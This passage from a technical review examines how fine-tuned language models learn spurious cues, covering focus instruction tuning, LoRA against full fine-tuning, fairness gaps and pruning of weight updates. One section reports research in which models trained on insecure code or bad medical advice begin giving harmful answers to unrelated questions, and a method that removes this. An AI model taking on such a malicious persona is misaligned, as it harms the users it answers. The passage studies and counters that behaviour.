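FIT clearly taught the models to switch between features, but ordinary LoRA training on true labels was slightly better at getting Llama and Mistral to ignore the cue, and 11 points better with Vicuna. The paper's main text instead compares FIT with the baseline in the fourth row, which makes FIT look much more robust. That baseline was trained on many labels that followed the genre, with nothing to indicate which ones, so it learned to rely on genre some of the time.

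The right half of the table provides little information about the untrained models, because they receive only an instruction to focus on genre, which doesn't specify that fiction means "neutral".

The experiment is also a weak test of robustness. Because genre didn't predict the label during training, ordinary LoRA had no shortcut to learn. When the models had to ignore genre, changing its link to the label barely affected the accuracy of ordinary LoRA, FIT or either prompted method (each had a standard deviation of 2.3 points or less across the four test sets). The trained models' advantage over the prompted ones in the left half of the table therefore seems to reflect better language inference rather than less reliance on genre. A stronger test would train ordinary LoRA and FIT on data in which genre predicts the label, then test them with the link reversed.

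In the same paper, telling the untrained models to ignore genre changed their accuracy by +0.3 points for Llama, −2.6 for Mistral and −2.2 for Vicuna. These models relied little on genre, so it isn't surprising that the instruction didn't help much.

BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, is more informative because models may have learned those stereotypes in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, telling the models to ignore the stereotype changed their accuracy by less than 5 points, and lowered Llama's. LoRA training on the correct answers brought all three models to at least 97% accuracy, including on kinds of bias absent from training. Models trained with FIT did about as well. They also learned to give the stereotyped answer on request, and did so 83% to 85% of the time for kinds of bias absent from training.

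FIT worked less well when cues overlapped. Lamb and colleagues trained Llama on two of the shortcuts in HANS, the word-overlap challenge set, and found that it followed instructions about a third less reliably. They suggest that the model couldn't distinguish the shortcuts, since one pair of sentences can fit all three.

Rewording the focus instructions hardly affected the accuracy of models trained with FIT, whereas prompt wording often matters a good deal for models without that training. The FIT-trained models' accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by less than a point. But FIT requires the developer to identify the cue and work out which label it suggests for each training example. A developer with that information could often balance the training data instead, as Lamb and colleagues did here, and ordinary fine-tuning might then be enough.

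### Naming the intended feature during training

Balancing the data is impossible if every training example fits both the cue and the intended rule. Suppose all the texts in one class are code with Spanish wording and all the texts in the other are English prose. A classifier could reach the same training accuracy by detecting either code or Spanish. Researchers tested many such pairs of features on Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, using English code and Spanish prose (or the equivalent for each pair) to see which feature the classifier had learned.

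They compared full fine-tuning with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen model's internal activations. From 37 features they made 663 pairs and trained on each pair in both possible combinations. The results fit a simple rule. Each feature has a strength, s, and for features A and B

preference for A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

The preference is the classifier's average log-odds of following feature A when the two features conflict. Strengths estimated from the other pairs predicted which feature the classifier followed in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for the probe. The language of a text was among the strongest features. Lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn a different feature.

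The researchers then named one feature in the prompt. To favour numbers, for instance, they told the model to classify each text by how many specific figures it contained and to ignore every other property. This usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards the named feature, including in most cases where that feature had been losing. The classifier relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because they had little room to gain. The probe, which averages activations over the whole text, hardly changed.

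A short calculation shows why the probe is hard to steer. Suppose that one feature shifts the average activation by +u or −u and the other shifts it by +v or −v, around a midpoint m. The two training classes then have averages m + u + v and m − u − v, so the probe learns to look along the direction u + v. A conflicting text sits at m + u − v, and its score relative to the midpoint is

(u − v) · (u + v) = |u|² − |v|²

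The probe therefore relies on whichever feature shifts the activations more. An instruction can affect the outcome only by changing the size of those shifts, and placing one before the text barely changed them. Fine-tuning instead trains the model's answer. If the model already understands the instruction, the rule it names is probably easier to learn than the cue.

Adding data can also determine which feature the classifier learns. When the researchers added texts with one of the two conflicting combinations, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier also got the other combination right in 69% of cases. This method usually failed when one feature was much stronger than the other, particularly for features such as lying. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, naming the feature worked well even for lying.

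They also put examples with both features in the prompt, without training the model. The ranking of features partly matched the one from fine-tuning (a rank correlation of about 0.63 over 32 pairs), but the preferences were about a sixth as large. A 1.7-billion-parameter model can barely classify from examples, so this is weak evidence that in-context learning resists cues.

An AI system carried out most of these experiments from human designs, and language models wrote and checked most of the texts. The write-up gives its overall account about an 80% chance of being correct and states that at least one of its conclusions is probably wrong. The training data is also an extreme case, because the two features always occur together. In the film task, however, 5% of the posters point to the wrong genre, so the data already favors the plot somewhat, and naming the plot in the prompt might make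 less difference.

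## LoRA and full fine-tuning under matched training

When LoRA and full fine-tuning give different results, the cause may be the training settings rather than the method. For example, full fine-tuning of a model with 3 billion weights did badly on reviews with planted dates, but an unsuitable learning rate could explain that. In a recent study of safety classifiers, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by about 2 points at learning rates taken from earlier work, but the gap vanished once the researchers used the same search to choose both rates.

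That study measures accuracy, so it can't show whether the two methods rely equally on spurious cues. Other researchers have compared the methods' accuracy across groups of people, or looked for shortcuts in the trained weights. Their results give little reason to think that LoRA's low rank protects a model from relying on spurious cues.

### A gap that depended on the learning rate

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, used LoRA and full fine-tuning to train models to label a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. They used two Ettin language models with 400 million weights each and the same pretraining data. One is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once, and the other is a decoder, which reads from left to right and can write text. They applied LoRA at rank 16 to every linear layer, which trained about 8 million weights, a fiftieth as many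 as full fine-tuning. With both methods, the models trained for one pass over the same 29,095 prompts, and most comparisons used 15 training seeds per method.

The main comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning is an equivalence test on the encoder, used to check whether the difference between them is too small to matter. An ordinary significance test only checks whether the difference could be zero, and a small or noisy study can miss a real difference. Before training, the researchers chose a margin of 2 percentage points of balanced accuracy in either direction. They then computed a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the methods count as equivalent. If it crosses the margin, the test is inconclusive.

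The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the difference is full fine-tuning minus LoRA.

| Model and output | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Difference | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label | From earlier work | 82.57 | 84.63 | 2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 | Inconclusive |
| Encoder, label | Selected by search | 84.45 | 84.07 | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 | Equivalent |
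| Decoder, label | From earlier work | 78.0 | 80.8 | 2.75 | 1.87 to 3.64 | Inconclusive |
| Decoder, written label | From earlier work | 78.7 | 81.3 | 2.65 | 1.59 to 3.70 | Inconclusive |
| Decoder, written label and reason | From earlier work | 82.7 | 82.6 | −0.08 | −1.25 to 1.08 | Equivalent |

The interval in the first row excludes zero, so full fine-tuning was ahead, but its true lead could be smaller or larger than 2 points.

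The team then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder and measured accuracy on separate validation prompts. LoRA's accuracy was 86.3% to 86.9% at the three lowest rates, 83.6% at its original rate, which came from earlier work, and 68.0% at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning's accuracy was 85.9% to 86.8% at rates up to its original one and 83.2% at five times that rate. The original rates had therefore lowered LoRA's accuracy much more than full fine-tuning's. Retraining at the selected rates also cut LoRA's standard deviation between seeds from 2.0 points to 0.7.

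LoRA's original learning rate may have been too high because of the factor that multiplies its update. Hu and colleagues set this factor to a constant divided by the rank, while Alderete and colleagues follow a later variant and divide by the square root of the rank. With their constant of 64 and rank of 16, the factor is 16 instead of 4, so a given learning rate changes the weights about four times as fast early in training. LoRA's best learning rate was a quarter of the original, which would roughly offset the larger factor. But full fine-tuning's best rate was also a quarter of its original, so the match may be a coincidence.

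The team did not run such a search for the decoder's learning rates. When they halved LoRA's learning rate for the written label, accuracy rose by 1.67 points. That would shrink the 2.65-point gap to about 1 point if full fine-tuning gained nothing from tuning its own learning rate.

Adding reasons to the training targets also closed the gap. In the last row, each training label was followed by a one-sentence reason from a larger model. This added 4.0 points for LoRA and 1.3 for full fine-tuning. The model writes the label first, so the reason can't influence it at test time and must help through training. A fixed sentence of the same length gave LoRA no gain, while reasons taken from other prompts with the same label gave 60% of the original gain. Some of LoRA's gain may reflect the untuned learning rate, but a comparison of the two methods with one kind of training target may not hold for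 another.

Comparisons between versions of LoRA have the same problem. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that tuning the learning rate affected LoRA and its variants far more than tuning the batch size, which is the number of examples in each training step. With a poor learning rate, a variant called PiSSA reached at most 16.1% accuracy, whatever the batch size.

### What this implies for tests of spurious cues

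Alderete and colleagues come closest to testing a spurious cue with a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program would. The trained models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of these prompts. Alarming words may be acting as a cue, but the test can't confirm this because it doesn't compare each prompt with the same request in less alarming words.

LoRA flagged more of the harmless prompts than full fine-tuning in three of the four pairings, all at the original learning rates. These results also varied a great deal between seeds. For some decoder models, the standard deviation reached 13 to 18 points, compared with about 1.5 points for accuracy on ordinary test prompts. The smallest difference between two methods that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

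2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of seeds per method. With 15 seeds, a σ of 1.5 allows a study to detect a difference of 1.5 points. If σ is 15, the smallest detectable difference is 15 points with 15 seeds, 34 points with three, and 59 points with one. Shuieh and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, and Chung and colleagues report no variation between seeds. If their measures are anywhere near this noisy, even large gaps between methods could be due to the seed.

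If a spurious cue predicts the label in both the training and validation data, the search for a learning rate may favour the rate at which the model best exploits the cue. A fair comparison would measure reliance on the cue at every rate in the search, then compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at rates where their ordinary accuracy is equal.

The ranking can also depend on the model. When Alderete and colleagues put the test prompts in capital letters, an irrelevant change, full fine-tuning's lead on the encoder grew by 4.2 points. On the decoder, LoRA went from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 points ahead.

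The same study includes a prompted model, Ministral 3 8B. It scored 76.8% on the ordinary test, below all the trained models, but flagged only 2.6% of the harmless prompts. On artificial attempts to get round safety rules, it scored 77.7%, compared with 55% to 70% for the trained models. As with LLaMA and RoBERTa, prompting is confounded with size, because Ministral is about 20 times larger than the trained models.

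### Accuracy in the worst group

*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods' accuracy across groups of people, using five seeds per method, and found no consistent pattern. When ViT-Base, an image model with 86 million weights, estimated people's ages from photographs, LoRA had lower worst-group accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the group affected was Black people. The difference disappeared with Swin-v2-Large, a stronger model. When Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B classified hate speech, the two methods had similar worst-group accuracy. LoRA's rank had little effect on these gaps.

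The comparison can also depend on the fairness measure. When ViT-Base classified people's gender, LoRA looked less fair than full fine-tuning by the equalized odds difference but equally fair by the demographic parity difference. The equalized odds difference is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the true positive rate and one in the false positive rate. The demographic parity difference is the gap in how often the model gives the positive answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose two groups each contain 50 women and 50 men, and "woman" is the positive answer. The model classifies everyone in one group correctly, but in the other it mistakes 20 women for men and 20 men for women. It answers "woman" 50 times in each group, so the demographic parity difference is zero, but the equalized odds difference is 0.4.

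A group's examples may simply be harder, so low accuracy for that group doesn't prove that the model relies on a spurious cue. Another experiment by Ding and colleagues comes closer to testing for this reliance. They trained models to translate into English from Turkish, which has no separate words for "he" and "she". In one training set, the English pronouns always followed stereotypes about occupations, so a person's job predicted the pronoun. Models trained on this set learned the stereotypes with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Mistral showed about the same bias with either method, while Llama-2 showed less with LoRA. With balanced training data, neither method produced a clear bias.

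A test of bias can mislead when a model gives nearly the same answer to every input. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on restaurant and shop reviews, then asked it yes-or-no questions about the reviewer's gender. With one prompt, the fully fine-tuned model answered "yes" for over 99% of 50,000 reviews, while the LoRA model answered "no" for 99%. Either model would have looked almost perfectly stable because its answer rarely changed.

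LoRA can leave large gaps between groups when the training data contains a spurious cue. *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* (2025) reports such gaps for a vision model adapted at rank 16.

| Data set | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (background goes with type of bird) | 90.4% | 75.5% |
| Animals (background goes with type of animal) | 88.2% | 54.8% |
| CelebA (hair colour goes with gender) | 96.1% | 40.0% |

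The paper doesn't test full fine-tuning on these three data sets, so it isn't clear whether updating every weight would have left larger or smaller gaps.

### Robustness to attacks and to natural shifts

Researchers also use "robustness" for things that have little to do with spurious cues. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted ViT-Base in seven ways and measured two kinds of robustness. The first, adversarial robustness, is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. Their attack changes each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range and searches for the changes that together raise the model's error most. The second is robustness to natural shifts, which they measured by training the model on one style of picture, such as clip art, and testing it on others, such as photographs.

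Adversarial robustness rose and then fell as training continued. On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, it peaked at about 25% after roughly 400 steps and ended near 10%, while ordinary accuracy climbed to about 90%. The researchers therefore recorded both figures throughout training and kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both. They summarised each method by the area under the curve through these points; a larger area means a better trade-off.

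| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

LoRA had the better trade-off on four of the five data sets. Full fine-tuning did best on natural shifts, with an average accuracy of 73%, but every method except training the last layer alone came fairly close. Neither test measures reliance on a spurious cue, because the attack can alter any pixel, including those that show the core feature, and a new style of drawing changes many features at once.

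Li and colleagues also offer a short calculation to explain why updating fewer weights might help. Their classifier adds up d weak features and picks a class from the sign of the total. Each feature leans towards the correct class by a small amount, η. Fine-tuning doubles the weight on k of the features. According to the paper, 99% accuracy then requires

η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d)

The formula wrongly counts each doubled feature as two independent ones, which is why it implies that updating more weights would let a model succeed with weaker and more fragile features. When fine-tuning doubles every weight, the total for every image doubles but keeps its sign, so the model makes the same predictions as before and the requirement is still 2.33/√d.

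### New directions in the weights

The trained weights may be more direct evidence of how the methods differ. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. Each piece has a strength, called its singular value, and researchers list the pieces from strongest to weakest.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these pieces before and after training. They found that LoRA, but not full fine-tuning, adds strong pieces whose directions are unlike any in the pretrained matrix. They call these pieces intruder dimensions. To count them, they took the ten strongest pieces of a trained matrix and found the most similar pretrained direction to each. A piece with no close match counted as an intruder.

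A new direction can differ from every pretrained one, even though the pretrained directions together span the whole space, because it can be a mixture of thousands of them. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a direction that mixes all 4096 pretrained directions equally has a cosine similarity of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, with each one.

Raising the rank can remove intruder dimensions. An earlier version of the paper, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), found none in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics at rank 2048, far above the ranks developers normally use.

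The intruder dimensions also cause forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training, the model got much better at predicting the kind of text used in pretraining and lost very little accuracy on the new task. LoRA still forgets less than full fine-tuning overall, but most of its forgetting comes from these few directions.

Nobody seems to have tested whether intruder dimensions encode spurious cues. If models rely on word overlap because they have forgotten some grammar, as Utama and colleagues propose, weakening these dimensions might make a LoRA model less dependent on overlap. An experimenter could test this on HANS without retraining the model.

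### Cutting the weakest part of an update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, look for shortcuts in fully fine-tuned models. They subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the update, then split the update into pieces. They add only the strongest pieces back to the pretrained weights, without further training.

They tested three models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on four data sets. In CivilComments, identity terms tend to go with toxic labels, and in the other three, word overlap goes with one of the labels. The spurious-group gap is the difference in accuracy between the majority group, where the cue fits the label, and the minority group. For each model and data set, Sun and Troitskii report the cut that shrank this gap most while costing less than 2 points of accuracy. The gap shrank in all 12 cases, by 23% to 68%, with only 5% to 20% of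 the pieces left. (The abstract claims a reduction of "up to 5×", but a 68% reduction is a factor of about 3.)

These reductions may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers seem to have chosen each cut and measured its effect on the same examples. The best of several cuts will look better on those examples than on new ones. Choosing the size of the cut this way also requires group labels, because a developer can't measure the gap without them. The researchers describe the method as label-free, but that is true only of making the cut.

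Sun and Troitskii suggest that the strongest pieces of the update encode the task and the weakest encode the shortcut. They found that keeping the weakest pieces or a random selection gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap, which supports this explanation. But removing pieces also moves the model partway back to its pretrained state, where the gap was smaller, and they acknowledge that this may explain some of the improvement. In the layers they examined, it took about 75% of the pieces to reach 90% of the update's total squared strength, so even keeping the top 20% discards roughly 30% or more of that total. A useful control would shrink the whole update by a constant factor to see whether the gap falls as much for the same loss of accuracy.

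They also planted a marker at the start of every negative film review and fine-tuned all the weights. In the test set, half of the reviews in each class had the marker. The smallest model's accuracy on this set fell from 88% before training to 51% afterwards, and was 83 points higher on reviews where the marker matched the label than on those where it didn't. The two groups are the same size, so its accuracy must have been about 92% on the first and 10% on the second, where it usually followed the marker. LoRA models behaved much the same when Sekhsaria and colleagues planted a date in every review of one class, so full fine-tuning offers no obvious protection against a cue this reliable.

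Cutting the update removed the model's reliance on the marker, but only by undoing the fine-tuning. With 5% of the pieces left, accuracy returned to 87%, almost exactly where it started.

### Blocking the strongest direction

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for the shortcut in the strongest component of a LoRA update rather than the weakest. They study unwanted traits in the training answers rather than cues in the inputs. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They argue that the code examples share a malicious persona, and that the model learns it along with the task.

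Their method rests on an assumption about gradients, which are the changes to the weights that each training example calls for. They treat each gradient as the sum of a shortcut part and a task part. The shortcut part points the same way in every example, so it builds up over training. The task part varies, because writing insecure code involves many different kinds of mistake, and so it spreads over many directions. Let a be the average size of the shortcut part, m the size of the average task part, and q the number of directions the task spreads over. They prove that, in a large data set, the match between the strongest piece and the shortcut is at least about

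1 − 2m / (a√q)

where 1 is a perfect match. If m is half of a and the task spreads over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8. The proof assumes that the shortcut pulls much harder than the task does, and the guarantee disappears if it doesn't.

The method trains the model twice:

1. Train an ordinary LoRA model and find the strongest piece of the update to each matrix, with output direction u and input direction v.
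2. Discard the update and start again from the pretrained model.
3. At every step of the new training run, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along that piece, replacing g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

This method blocks only one direction in each matrix and leaves intact anything the pretrained model already stored there. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, it eliminated the harmful answers and kept 98% of the gain in task performance. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced harmful answers about fivefold.

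However, the block may be incomplete, because the derivation assumes that training changes the weight matrix directly. LoRA instead changes two small matrices, A and B, and their product can move along the blocked direction even when the gradient has no component there.

The two papers place the shortcut at opposite ends of the list, but both may be right. A persona behind every training answer could easily have a stronger influence than the task, while identity terms in CivilComments probably predict toxicity less well than insults do. A shortcut's position would then depend on its strength, and a developer who guessed the position wrong could remove the task and keep the shortcut.

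### Why a low rank doesn't remove the shortcut

LoRA doesn't necessarily resist shortcuts by design, though Sun and Troitskii's results might suggest that it does. Even if keeping a few strong components of an update reduces reliance on a cue, training with only a few components may not, and a small example shows why.

Suppose that t is the input direction for a film's plot, c is the direction for its poster's colours, and u is the output direction that means "horror". Full fine-tuning might learn to respond strongly to the plot and weakly to the colours. If both push the output along u, the update is

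10utᵀ + 2ucᵀ = u(10t + 2c)ᵀ

If the plot and the colours push the output in the same direction, u, the update is u(10t + 2c)ᵀ. This has rank 1, so a rank-1 LoRA update can hold both the task and the shortcut, and truncation can't separate them. Truncation can remove the shortcut only if the colours push the output in a different direction, w. The update is then 10utᵀ + 2wcᵀ, and if the directions are at right angles, truncating it to rank 1 leaves only the plot. But rank-1 LoRA trained on the same films could still learn u(10t + 2c)ᵀ, because using the colours helps reduce the training error.

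Sun and Troitskii's own LoRA results are consistent with this pattern. They trained LoRA models on CivilComments at ranks from 16 to 256, and none matched full fine-tuning's accuracy while shrinking the gap. Some of the low-rank models had smaller gaps but were also less accurate. The paper doesn't report a search for LoRA's learning rate, so better tuning might change this result.

In the planted-cue experiments, the gap on IMDB under heavy injection was also largest at rank 1, but most of that difference disappeared with longer training.
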